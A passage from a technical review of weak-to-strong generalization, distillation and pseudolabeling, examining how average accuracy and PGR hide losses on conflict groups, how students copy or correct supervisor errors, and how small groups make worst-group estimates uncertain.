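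The prediction of equal risk on both groups is less certain. It still holds if the student's features don't distinguish the groups, but a strong vision model can usually tell water from land. Both models' features then change with the group, so they are correlated even if the models represent the background in unrelated ways. The student can use this correlation to reproduce errors that its supervisor makes mainly on one group.

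The effect can be large. In one example, the supervisor has a conflict share of 5%, the unlabeled data are balanced, and the groups are equally far apart in both models' features, with D = 20 and one group feature per model. The published formula gives the student a risk of 5.05 on both groups, while the corrected calculation gives 1.37 on majority cases and 9.06 on conflict cases.

The measured accuracies don't depend on any of these formulas, so they are better evidence that a student usually gains less when its unlabeled data and its supervisor's labeled data have very different conflict shares.

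## Unequal gains under distribution shift, distillation and pseudolabels

Besides the study by Liu and colleagues, several lines of research have measured which cases benefit when one model learns from another's labels. None of them combines a planted cue with a weak supervisor and a stronger student, so their results apply only partly here. In all of them, gains are often uneven, and the average gain can be positive even when some groups lose accuracy.

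### Nineteen kinds of damaged photograph

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor label images unlike those it was trained on. AlexNet, trained on ordinary photographs, labeled images from ImageNet-C, which contains such photographs damaged in 19 ways, including blur, noise and artificial fog. The researchers trained a DINO student on these labels and tested it on other images with the same damage. They trained the ceiling model on true labels for the damaged images.

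On undamaged photographs, the student recovered 74% of the gap. On 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, it did worse than AlexNet:

| PGR | Kinds of damage |
|---|---|
| 28% to 33% | Saturation, brightness |
| 9% | Elastic distortion |
| 1% to 3% | Gaussian blur, defocus blur, JPEG compression, pixelation, contrast |
| −1% to 0% | Spatter, snow, fog, speckle noise |
| −3% to −1% | Motion blur, zoom blur, Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, frost |
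| −8% | Glass blur |

The 19 values have a mean of 3.2% but a median of −0.2%. Saturation and brightness account for all of the positive mean, since the other 17 values average zero.

The count of 11 is less reliable than it looks, because each value averages two versions of the experiment that gave different counts. With a ready-made AlexNet, PGR averaged 6.7% and was negative for 6 kinds of damage. When the researchers retrained AlexNet's classification layer from scratch, PGR averaged −0.2% and was negative for 14. One of those 14 values seems to be a mistake. The published PGR for fog is −2.75%, but the student was slightly more accurate than AlexNet (14.04% versus 13.92%), which implies a PGR of about +0.4%. Correcting this value would reduce the count from 11 to 10.

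The losses were also small. The largest in the second version was 1.7 points, on glass blur. The student's small gains matter more, because there was so much room to improve. On 12 of the 19 kinds of damage, the ceiling model was more than 25 points ahead of AlexNet.

The student gained most where its supervisor was most accurate. The ready-made AlexNet did best on saturation, brightness, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, with accuracies between 38% and 46%, and these gave the four highest PGRs, in that order. On the 11 kinds of damage where AlexNet scored below 15%, PGR stayed below 6%.

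Conflict cases may resemble these images in that a supervisor trained on skewed data has seen few of them. But blur doesn't point to a particular wrong label as a misleading background does. Jeon and colleagues also treat each kind of damage as a separate domain, so their domains are more like separate tasks than groups within one test. Their results are good evidence that averaging PGRs can hide failures, but weaker evidence about what a single student does with conflict cases.

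### Satellite images and reviews without group scores

The same researchers tested students on real changes in data, using datasets from the *WILDS* collection (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). Two of these datasets have a recommended score other than the overall average. For FMoW, where a model identifies land or building use from satellite images, the WILDS protocol uses accuracy in the worst region, according to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023). That region was generally Africa in the *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) experiments. The standard calculation leaves out images in the catch-all category "Other", as *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) explains.

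In Amazon-WILDS, a model predicts star ratings from review text. The recommended score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, so the model is at least that accurate for about nine in ten of them. This percentile is a sensible substitute for worst-group accuracy because, with thousands of reviewers, the minimum could depend on one person with unusual habits.

Jeon and colleagues report neither score. They give only average accuracy and the PGR calculated from it:

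| Dataset | Supervisor | Ordinary student | Student trained with RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (AlexNet to DINO) | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Amazon-WILDS (Llama 1B to Llama 8B) | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The paper's own method, RAVEN, raised PGR from 11% to 75% on Amazon-WILDS, but we can't tell whether the reviewers with the least accurate predictions benefited. On FMoW, we can't tell whether accuracy in Africa rose or fell. The paper's headline average similarly obscures differences between datasets. Ordinary training had a mean PGR of 1.8% over three image datasets, although its PGR on FMoW was −1.3%.

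Group scores are particularly useful for evaluating RAVEN because its training method could reinforce errors that its supervisors share. RAVEN learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors while it trains the student, starting with only the images on which they all agree. In the main experiments, the supervisors for a given task differ mostly in their random seeds. If they had all learned that water means "waterbird", they would agree on the wrong label for many landbirds on water, and RAVEN would treat those images as reliable. Nobody has tested this with a planted cue.

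RAVEN also gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset, so it can't rely on one supervisor for Africa and another for Asia. This could matter because different supervisors did well at different locations in iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps. When the researchers tried separate weights for every image, the mean PGR fell from 16.1% to 11.7%, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning so many weights.

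### Fairness, robustness and privacy beside accuracy

A student can also gain accuracy without picking up other properties its developers want. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured four such properties, using a language model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million. It counted a property as generalizing from weak to strong if the student did better on it than the supervisor but worse than the ceiling model.

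They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. In the first, they trained only the supervisor for the property as well as for accuracy. In the second, they trained both the supervisor and the student this way.

| Models trained for the property | Fairness | Robustness to unfamiliar styles | Robustness to adversarial changes | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
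| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the failures reflect the criterion more than the student's performance. Training the supervisor to resist adversarial changes (small edits designed to cause errors) raised its accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%. The student improved too, but no longer beat its supervisor. The privacy test measured how often a model reproduced sensitive text from its training data. The ceiling model did no better on this test than the supervisor, because larger models memorize more, so the student could not have met the criterion. Training the supervisor and student for privacy still reduced the student's rate from 45% to 26%.

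The fairness result is the most relevant to spurious cues. The models predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers measured the *demographic parity difference*, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. Under ordinary training, the student was about as unfair as its supervisor. It became fairer than its supervisor only when training penalized both models for predictions that varied with sex. Computing that penalty requires data on each person's sex, just as many methods for protecting conflict groups require group labels.

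However, demographic parity is a poor substitute for group accuracy. Suppose 30% of the men and 12% of the women in a test set were high earners. A perfect model would have a demographic parity difference of 18 points, while a model that labeled a random 20% of each group as high earners would have a difference of zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared how often each model correctly identified male and female high earners. These rates are the accuracies for two of the four groups defined by sex and income. The pattern was the same, so a student trained for fairness can reduce the gap in accuracy between two groups. But the gap could have shrunk only because accuracy fell for the group with higher accuracy. The robustness scores are also averages, and the adversarial score, for example, combines six language tasks and five kinds of attack.

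### When a strong teacher trains a small student

Researchers found uneven gains in *distillation* before anyone studied weak-to-strong training. In distillation, a large teacher model usually trains a smaller student model that takes less compute to run. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, often mixed with true labels.

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) asked whether distillation helps every group. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, they compared distilled students with the same models trained only on true labels. The number in each model's name is its number of layers. Some students were the same size as their teachers.

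| Teacher → student | Change in average accuracy | Change on the ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | +0.39 points | −0.43 points |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-34 | +0.39 points | −2.05 points |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | −0.09 points | −1.00 points |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | +0.42 points | −2.60 points |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | +0.15 points | −3.60 points |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | −0.13 points | −3.80 points |

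Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell in all six comparisons, while the average rose in four. Ten classes make up 1% of the test, so a loss of 2.60 points on them lowers the average by less than 0.03 points.

On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset with 100 classes, distillation instead improved both average and worst-class accuracy. When the researchers made some of those classes rare, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. The single worst class scored 0% with or without distillation, so any harm could not have shown up in worst-class accuracy. On the same census task that Pawelczyk and colleagues later used, distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

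Lukasik and colleagues trace the losses to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong. Their remedy reduces the teacher's influence on those classes and relies more on true labels. On the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes, it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2% and also improved average accuracy. A weak-to-strong student couldn't use this remedy because it has no true labels.

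These experiments also differ from the usual weak-to-strong comparison because their baseline is a student trained only on true labels, which corresponds to the ceiling model rather than the supervisor. The losses therefore show that students fell short of the ceiling on their worst classes, which is a milder failure than falling below the supervisor.

#### What later studies found

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, tested each class for a change in accuracy relative to the overall change. They found statistically significant changes in up to 41% of classes. Their threshold would flag about 5% of classes by chance, so some of the smaller counts are weaker evidence. When they compared distilled students with ordinary ones on CIFAR-100, 4 to 9 of the 100 classes changed, close to the number expected by chance. On ImageNet, 77 to more than 200 of the 1,000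 classes changed, well above the 50 expected.

They also found that distillation can help disadvantaged groups. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme, made students fairer across demographic groups, sometimes fairer than their teachers. The benefit disappeared at very high temperatures.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) is the distillation study closest to the planted-cue setting. It trained teachers on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, using methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious cues. The harder test was worst-group accuracy for images and, for text, accuracy on a separate set of examples where the usual cues fail. Teachers beat their students by an average of 5.1 points on ordinary tests and 7.3 points on the harder ones. Distillation improved ordinary scores over training on true labels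 alone, but left scores on the harder tests almost unchanged.

Average accuracy would therefore make distillation look more useful than worst-group accuracy would. How far this applies to weak-to-strong training is uncertain, because these students were usually smaller than their teachers and may have lacked the capacity to learn what the teachers knew. Cheng and colleagues found that the losses shrank when the student and teacher were closer in size. They also found cases that students got right and teachers got wrong, which should be more common when the student is the stronger model.

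*Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (Fasth and Singh, 2025) argues that small students rely on simpler features, which can increase errors in groups affected by spurious correlations while overall accuracy stays close to the teacher's. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is more likely than the student to have this weakness. *FERD* (2025) measured accuracy by class, with and without deliberate attacks on the images. Students were strong and weak on much the same classes as their teachers, even though they had trained on equal numbers of images from each class.

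*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that common remedies, such as keeping only confident labels or combining several teachers, still train the student to imitate its teacher. Liu and colleagues' selection of confident images and RAVEN's combination of supervisors are open to the same objection, although both improved average accuracy in their own tests.

A gap between groups should be reported with each group's accuracy. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (September 2026) found that distillation on census data widened the largest difference in error rates between racial groups from 0.431 to 0.490, even though the student identified a larger share of true high earners in every racial group. The gap grew because some groups gained more than others. Some groups had as few as 20 people, so one or two predictions could account for much of the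 change.

### The benefit ratio in semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning is closer to weak-to-strong training in one way, because pseudolabels replace missing true labels. A model learns from a small labeled dataset, produces labels for a larger unlabeled one, and then learns from both. Zhu and colleagues measure the result for each group with the *benefit ratio*:

benefit ratio = (semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy)

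The baseline model learns only from the small labeled dataset, and the ideal model learns from true labels for all the data. This is the formula for group PGR, with the baseline model as the supervisor, the semi-supervised model as the student and the ideal model as the ceiling.

The experiments differ more than the formulas. All three models have the same capacity, so the semi-supervised model has no extra ability for the pseudolabels to elicit. It also keeps training on the small set of true labels, which a weak-to-strong student is never trained on.

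Zhu and colleagues found that groups with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. In one experiment on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, accuracy on automobiles started high and kept rising, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. In a version with fewer labels for half the classes, accuracy on dogs fell. Gains can be unequal even without rare groups, since some classes in CIFAR-100 had negative ratios although all the classes were the same size.

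Their experiment on toxic online comments is closer to the spurious-cue setting. They formed eight groups by crossing the true label, toxic or nontoxic, with the race that a comment mentioned. The means below give each group equal weight:

| Training data | Groups with a negative ratio | Lowest ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labeled comments, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | −13.8% | 12.5% |
| 400 labeled comments, labeled data balanced | 2 of 8 | −11.3% | 13.0% |
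| 400 labeled comments, all data balanced | 1 of 8 | −7.4% | 13.7% |
| 800 labeled comments, all data balanced | 0 of 8 | 3.9% | 15.1% |

With unbalanced data, the groups that lost were toxic comments mentioning white people and nontoxic comments mentioning Black or Latin people. Balancing the data and adding labels removed all three losses, but the mean ratio rose by less than three points, so it didn't reflect most of the improvement.

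The ratios for individual groups are probably noisy. Nontoxic comments mentioning white people had the highest ratio with unbalanced data, at 29.5%, and the only negative one when all the data was balanced with 400 labels. The overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one group.

#### Why groups that start behind can lose

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing upper limits on the models' errors. Let N_L be the number of labeled examples that help the model learn about a group, N the number when unlabeled examples are included, and η the share of wrong labels in the combined data. Their estimate of the benefit ratio is

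1 − η / Δ, where Δ = √(2 log(4/δ) / N_L) − √(2 log(4/δ) / N).

Here Δ is the benefit of having more examples, and δ is the allowed probability that the limits fail. With 400 labeled examples, 10,000 examples in total and δ = 0.05, Δ is about 0.12. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the estimated ratio is about 0.6. If 20% are wrong, it is about −0.7, because the harm from the wrong labels outweighs the benefit of the extra examples.

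These are estimates from worst-case limits, so the exact values mean little. But the reasoning fits the results with damaged photographs, where students gained most on the images that AlexNet labeled best. It is probably too pessimistic for weak-to-strong training, because it counts every wrong pseudolabel against the student, even though a stronger student can correct some of them.

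## Supervisor errors corrected and copied

Test cases often have no group labels, but researchers can still divide them by whether the weak supervisor answered correctly. This requires true labels, but it doesn't require naming a spurious cue or defining groups first.

### Two rates behind every gain

The student's *correction rate* is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student gets right. Its *new-error rate* is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student gets wrong. Write w for the supervisor's accuracy, f for the correction rate and n for the new-error rate. The student keeps a share 1 − n of the supervisor's correct answers and fixes a share f of its errors, so the student's accuracy is

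w (1 − n) + (1 − w) f.

Subtracting the supervisor's accuracy, w, leaves

gain = (1 − w) f − w n.

The gain is therefore the supervisor's error rate times the correction rate, minus the supervisor's accuracy times the new-error rate.

Under the formula, a student can match its supervisor's accuracy, and so have a PGR of 0, without simply imitating it. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, a student gains eight percentage points by correcting 40% of the supervisor's errors, but loses them by erring on 10% of the examples the supervisor labels correctly.

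A given new-error rate lowers the student's accuracy more when the supervisor is more accurate. At 80% supervisor accuracy, there are four correct answers for every error, so the student is more accurate than the supervisor only if its correction rate is more than four times its new-error rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as high.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Burns and colleagues used much the same split in 2023. They measured *student-supervisor agreement*, the share of test cases on which the two models give the same answer, both overall and separately for cases the supervisor got right and cases it got wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the two separate figures are 1 − n and 1 − f. When there are more possible answers, as with chess moves, the student can also replace the supervisor's error with a different one, so it may not copy every error it fails to correct.

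After plain fine-tuning, the student's agreement with its supervisor was high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy only if the student copies some of the supervisor's errors. On yes-or-no questions, it also means that the student copied the supervisor's errors more often than it missed questions the supervisor had answered correctly.

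Students also picked up errors as training went on. In reward modeling, when students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Students learned errors much faster when Burns and colleagues placed the errors on the longest examples, so that they followed a simple rule.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor less, especially on the cases it got wrong, even though they had more capacity to fit the pseudolabels. The modified objective that lets a student keep its confident answers lowered agreement further, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a handful of settings where this objective worked best, the student matched the truth more often than it matched its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, this happens exactly when the correction rate is above 50%.

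*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation of when students correct their supervisor's errors. The paper divides the pseudolabeled examples of each class into those with right and wrong labels, and assumes that the student usually gives similar examples the same answer. If a mislabeled example resembles many correctly labeled ones from its class, a student that copies the error will tend to get those neighbors wrong too. This worsens its fit to the training labels, so training favors the correct answer.

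This could help with a mislabeled waterbird on land if the student represents it as similar to waterbirds on water. If the background dominates the representation, the image has few such neighbors, and little stops the student from copying the error. The theory also requires that fewer than half of the pseudolabels be wrong in each part of the data it covers. A class may meet that condition as a whole even if its conflict cases don't. In case A, for example, the supervisor got 60% of conflict cases wrong.

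### Errors that supervisor and student share

A student is more likely to correct its supervisor if the two models start with different weaknesses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether error similarity predicts gains. They built on *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

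(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would both be right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so their expected overlap is 68%. If the observed overlap is 84%, their error consistency is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes different wrong answers.

One study paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained every pair on 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they were initially more similar to their supervisors. The correlation between initial similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

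The result is weaker evidence about correction than it first appears. Goel and colleagues measured gain from the student's starting accuracy, which averaged 75.1%. Supervisors averaged 79.2%, and students averaged 82.5% after training, so 4.1 of the 7.4 points gained only brought students level with their supervisors. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs, so the 180 training runs are closer to 15 independent observations. The researchers had also dropped three other supervisors after training with them made students worse on some tasks.

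Their second analysis is more useful here. It divides the test cases by whether the supervisor was right and also by whether the same strong model was right after training on true labels. The table gives the weak-to-strong student's accuracy in each part:

| | Strong model trained on true labels is right | Strong model trained on true labels is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor is right | 97% | 42% |
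| Supervisor is wrong | 72% | 12% |

Students corrected 72% of the supervisor's errors when the strong model could learn the answer from true labels, but only 12% when it couldn't. The 12% may be mostly due to chance, because retraining a model on a different half of the data changed about 11% of its answers.

The average accuracies imply that about half of the supervisors' errors were in the second category. Combining all four parts gives a correction rate of roughly 41% and a new-error rate of roughly 5%. These estimates imply a gain of 4.7 points over the supervisor instead of the reported 3.3, probably because the tasks differ in how many cases fall into each part. A low correction rate still doesn't prove that the strong model is imitating its supervisor, since some of the supervisor's errors are on questions the strong model can't answer either. The fair comparison is with the ceiling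 model's correction rate on the same errors.

Correction rates should also be measured on new examples. Students corrected only 56% of the errors that the strong model could avoid on their training examples, compared with 72% on the test set.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes than their accuracy would explain. If supervisors and students follow the same trend, students will have fewer errors to correct. But the study compared models of similar ability, so it isn't direct evidence about weak supervisors and strong students.

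### Disagreement as a measure of gain

If a student improves by rejecting its supervisor's mistakes, the amount of disagreement might indicate how much it improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks with numerical answers. They define *misfit* as the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's, and show that the student's squared error is at most the supervisor's minus the misfit. The gain is therefore at least as large as the misfit. The proof assumes that the student can represent the true answers, that it can learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn, and that it finds the best fit to the pseudolabels. Under these assumptions, the student's answers are the closest point to the supervisor's in a set that also contains the truth, so the inequality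 follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

In simulations, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. It also tracked the misfit on real molecular data, though less precisely. On one molecular dataset, the misfit was larger than the supervisor's error for four of eight supervisors. The gain must have been smaller than the misfit in those four cases, because a squared error can't fall below zero.

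Misfit is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show which group gained. In a small example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, the correct answer is always 0. The supervisor answers 1 on the majority group, which is 95% of cases, and 0 on the conflict cases. The student can learn only one number, which it gives for every case. The best fit to the supervisor's answers is 0.95.

| | Majority (95%) | Conflict (5%) | Average |
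|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.950 |
| Student's squared error | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Gain | 0.098 | −0.903 | 0.048 |
| Squared difference between student and supervisor | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.048 |

The average gain equals the misfit, as the theorem allows. But the student did far worse than its supervisor on conflict cases, which account for 95% of the misfit. Calculating misfit separately for each group would therefore make the result more misleading.

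Even the overall result can fail when the student can't represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their weak and strong models and found that misfit then matched the *loss* in accuracy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two versions of a task with the same inputs, supervisor and student but different true answers, so nobody could tell them apart without true labels. The misfit is 1 in both, but the student is less accurate than the supervisor in one version (squared errors of 4.25 and 3.25) and more accurate in the other (8.25 and 11.25).

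Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the guarantee to classification with cross-entropy loss, but only if the student minimizes a different measure of disagreement from the usual one. Their guarantee also concerns the loss, which can improve while accuracy falls. For more ordinary training, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the student's error stays close to the supervisor's when the two disagree little, but can be much lower or much higher when they disagree a lot.

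On yes-or-no questions, the student and supervisor disagree whenever the student corrects an error or makes a new one, so their disagreement rate is (1 − w) f + w n. The student's gain in accuracy is that rate minus 2wn, where wn is the share of all cases that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong. If they disagree on 10% of cases, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from ten points below the supervisor's to ten points above it.

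### The two rates by group

The following counts reproduce the supervisor's and student's accuracies in case A on 10,000 yes-or-no test examples:

| | Majority | Conflict | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors | 1,900 | 300 | 2,200 |
| Errors corrected | 1,140 | 15 | 1,155 |
| Correction rate | 60% | 5% | 52.5% |
| Supervisor's correct answers | 7,600 | 200 | 7,800 |
| Correct answers lost | 190 | 65 | 255 |
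| New-error rate | 2.5% | 32.5% | 3.3% |
| Net change in correct answers | +950 | −50 | +900 |

Unlike average accuracy and PGR, the pooled rates show that the student copied 1,045 of its supervisor's 2,200 errors. The rates still look good, because the student corrected more than half of the errors and got few questions wrong that the supervisor had answered correctly. Its agreement with the supervisor, 85.9%, is also below its accuracy of 87%. By that standard, it would be among the most successful students that Burns and colleagues trained.

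On the 500 conflict cases, the student copied 95% of its supervisor's errors and corrected 5%. The ceiling model got 350 of these cases right and the supervisor got only 200, so the ceiling model must have corrected at least 150 of the supervisor's 300 errors, or 50%. The difficulty of the cases therefore doesn't explain why the student copied so many errors.

The rate of disagreement between the two models would not have revealed the problem either. It was similar for majority cases (14%) and conflict cases (16%), but the student gained ten points on the first group and lost ten on the second.

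The pooled figures hide the conflict group's results because they weight each group by its share of the cases. Conflict cases make up 14% of the supervisor's errors, so they have a modest effect on the pooled correction rate. They make up only 2.6% of the supervisor's correct answers, so even if the student had gotten all 200 of these cases wrong, the pooled new-error rate would have risen only from 3.3% to 5%.

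Calculating both rates for each group would also help explain results like those of Liu and colleagues, by showing whether low worst-group accuracy comes from copied errors or new ones. The pooled rates aren't enough, because a student that corrected 52.5% of errors and lost 3.3% of correct answers in both groups would have the same average accuracy and PGR as the student in the table, but would get about 70% of conflict cases right instead of 30%.

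## Small groups, missing group labels and disputed groupings

Splitting results by group means each figure is based on fewer examples. In case A, the student's correction rate on conflict cases came from 300 of the 10,000 test examples. Worst-group accuracy depends on one group, so chance affects it more than it affects average accuracy. It also requires group labels, and it can change with how the groups are defined.

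### How much chance affects one group

If a model's true accuracy on a group is a and the test has n images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. Liu and colleagues used test sets with 451 images per group for Waterbirds, 250 for BG-COCO and 198 for BFFHQ. At 60% accuracy, the intervals are about ±4.5, ±6.1 and ±6.8 percentage points.

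Without balanced test sets, the intervals would be much wider. A random sample the size of the actual Waterbirds test set (1,804 images), drawn with the dataset's natural mix, would include only about 21 waterbirds on land, and the interval for that group would be 21 points either way. Narrowing it to two points takes about 2,300 images from the group, which means 9,200 images in a balanced test set or nearly 200,000 in a random sample. Liu and colleagues made more images for the rare Waterbirds groups by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They couldn't do this with the real faces in BFFHQ, so they combined several versions of that dataset.

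The formula assumes that test cases are independent. When many cases come from the same person, the number of people matters more than the number of cases. *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used a dataset of only 57 students and tested its models on held-out students, each of whom supplied many test cases. Its training method narrowed the differences in error between gender and age groups on validation data, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to the held-out students.

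Comparing two models takes less data than measuring either one precisely, as long as both answer the same cases. Suppose a supervisor gets 119 of 198 conflict images right, and its student corrects 16 of its errors but makes 4 new ones, for a gain of 6.1 points. If the models had been tested on separate sets of images, the margin of error on that gain would be 9.5 points, and the gain could easily be chance. When both are tested on the same images, only the 20 images where exactly one model is right add uncertainty, and the margin shrinks to 4.3 points.

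### Why a group's PGR is less certain than its accuracy

A group PGR combines three measured accuracies and divides by the gap between two of them. Write V_w, V_s and V_c for the squared standard errors of the supervisor, student and ceiling model. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of a PGR of r is approximately

√(V_s + r² V_c + (1 − r)² V_w) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy).

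Suppose the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling model score 60%, 70% and 80% on a group of 198 images. The student's accuracy is uncertain by 6.4 points either way. Dividing by the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling gives an uncertainty of 32 points in PGR, and uncertainty about the other two models raises it to 39. The group PGR is therefore 50%, with an interval from about 11% to 89%. With 451 images, the interval would still extend 26 points either way.

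Scoring all three models on the same images also narrows the interval. If their errors overlapped as much as these accuracies allow, the interval with 198 images would be 16 points either way. For real models it should be between 16 and 39 points either way, so researchers need each model's answer to each image to calculate it.

Small gaps between the supervisor and the ceiling model are a bigger problem in a small group than on a whole test set, because they are harder to measure. If the supervisor scores 75% and the ceiling model 80% on 198 images, and their errors are unrelated, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so even its sign is uncertain.

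### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups. The measured accuracies will vary around 80% by chance, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. On average, the lowest of four such estimates is about 1.03 standard errors below the true value. With 198 images per group, the standard error is 2.8 points, so measured worst-group accuracy will average about 77%.

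The bias nearly disappears when one group is clearly the worst. If the true accuracies were 60%, 80%, 80% and 80%, the first group would almost always have the lowest measured accuracy, and its score would be right on average. The measured gain from weak-to-strong training can therefore be distorted when the bias differs between supervisor and student. If the supervisor has those accuracies and the student has 80% on every group, the true gain in worst-group accuracy is 20 points, but the expected measured gain is only 17. The student's groups are tied, so its lowest measured score tends to fall below 80%.

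Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this bias if every run uses the same test images. A better remedy is to find the worst group on half of the test set and measure its accuracy on the other half. In the example with four equal groups, this gives 80% on average. However, the interval is wider, and when groups are close in accuracy, this method may measure the wrong one.

The gap between the best and worst group has a similar bias, but upward. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that this gap and five other common measures of differences between groups overstate the true differences, and that bootstrapping, which recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the data, can give badly wrong intervals. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance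 between groups. None of the 1,000 intervals contained the true variance of zero.

The intervals failed because resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data. When Lum and colleagues subtracted the expected effect of both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value. On real census data, ordinary intervals indicated clear differences between racial groups, and between age groups, in how often a model identified high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

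Bootstrapping worst-group accuracy causes a problem similar to the one Lum and colleagues describe, though they didn't study this measure. For the model with 80% accuracy on each of four groups of 198 images, the average worst-group accuracy across resamples would be about 76%, further below the true 80% than the original 77%. Computing a separate interval for each group avoids this problem.

#### Borrowing data from other groups

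When a group can't be made larger, statisticians can combine its results with those of other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes diabetes data in which almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people. If a model is 80% accurate on a group of 25, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 points either way. Combining results across groups adds some bias but can reduce the random error by more.

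*SureMap* (2024) compares several such methods on samples of larger datasets, where the full data gives a good estimate of the truth. Its own method was the most accurate on diabetes and census data, and the improvement was greatest for small groups. Using the overall average for every group worked best when data was extremely scarce, but other methods did better with even modestly more data.

Pooling data across groups could hide the failures that worst-group accuracy is meant to reveal. Suppose a model gets 90% of all cases right but only 10 of 25 conflict cases, or 40%. The standard error for 25 cases is about 10 points. If true group accuracies are assumed to differ from the average by about 10 points too, a simple pooling method would move the estimate roughly halfway to the average, to 65%. This may reduce the typical error over many groups, but the assumption is poor when there is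 reason to expect unusually low accuracy in one group. Pooling only among conflict groups would be safer.

### Finding groups nobody has labeled

A researcher who doesn't know which cue misled the supervisor can't form conflict groups. *Slice discovery* methods search for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes one called GEORGE, which clusters the model's internal representations within each class. The reasoning is that the model would do equally well on two kinds of case if their representations were identical, so a difference in accuracy means the representations differ at least somewhat. Clustering may still fail to separate them.

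*Domino* (2022) counts a search as successful if, for every truly failing group, at least one discovered group consists mostly of its members. Waterbirds allows this kind of test because its conflict groups are known. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, matched each conflict group to the most similar discovered group. They then measured how many of the discovered group's ten most typical images, and how many of all its images, belonged to the conflict group. These are the results for an ordinary network:

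| Method | Ten most typical images from the conflict group | All images from the conflict group |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 5% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 15% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 25% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 5% |
| K-means clustering | 5% | 5% |

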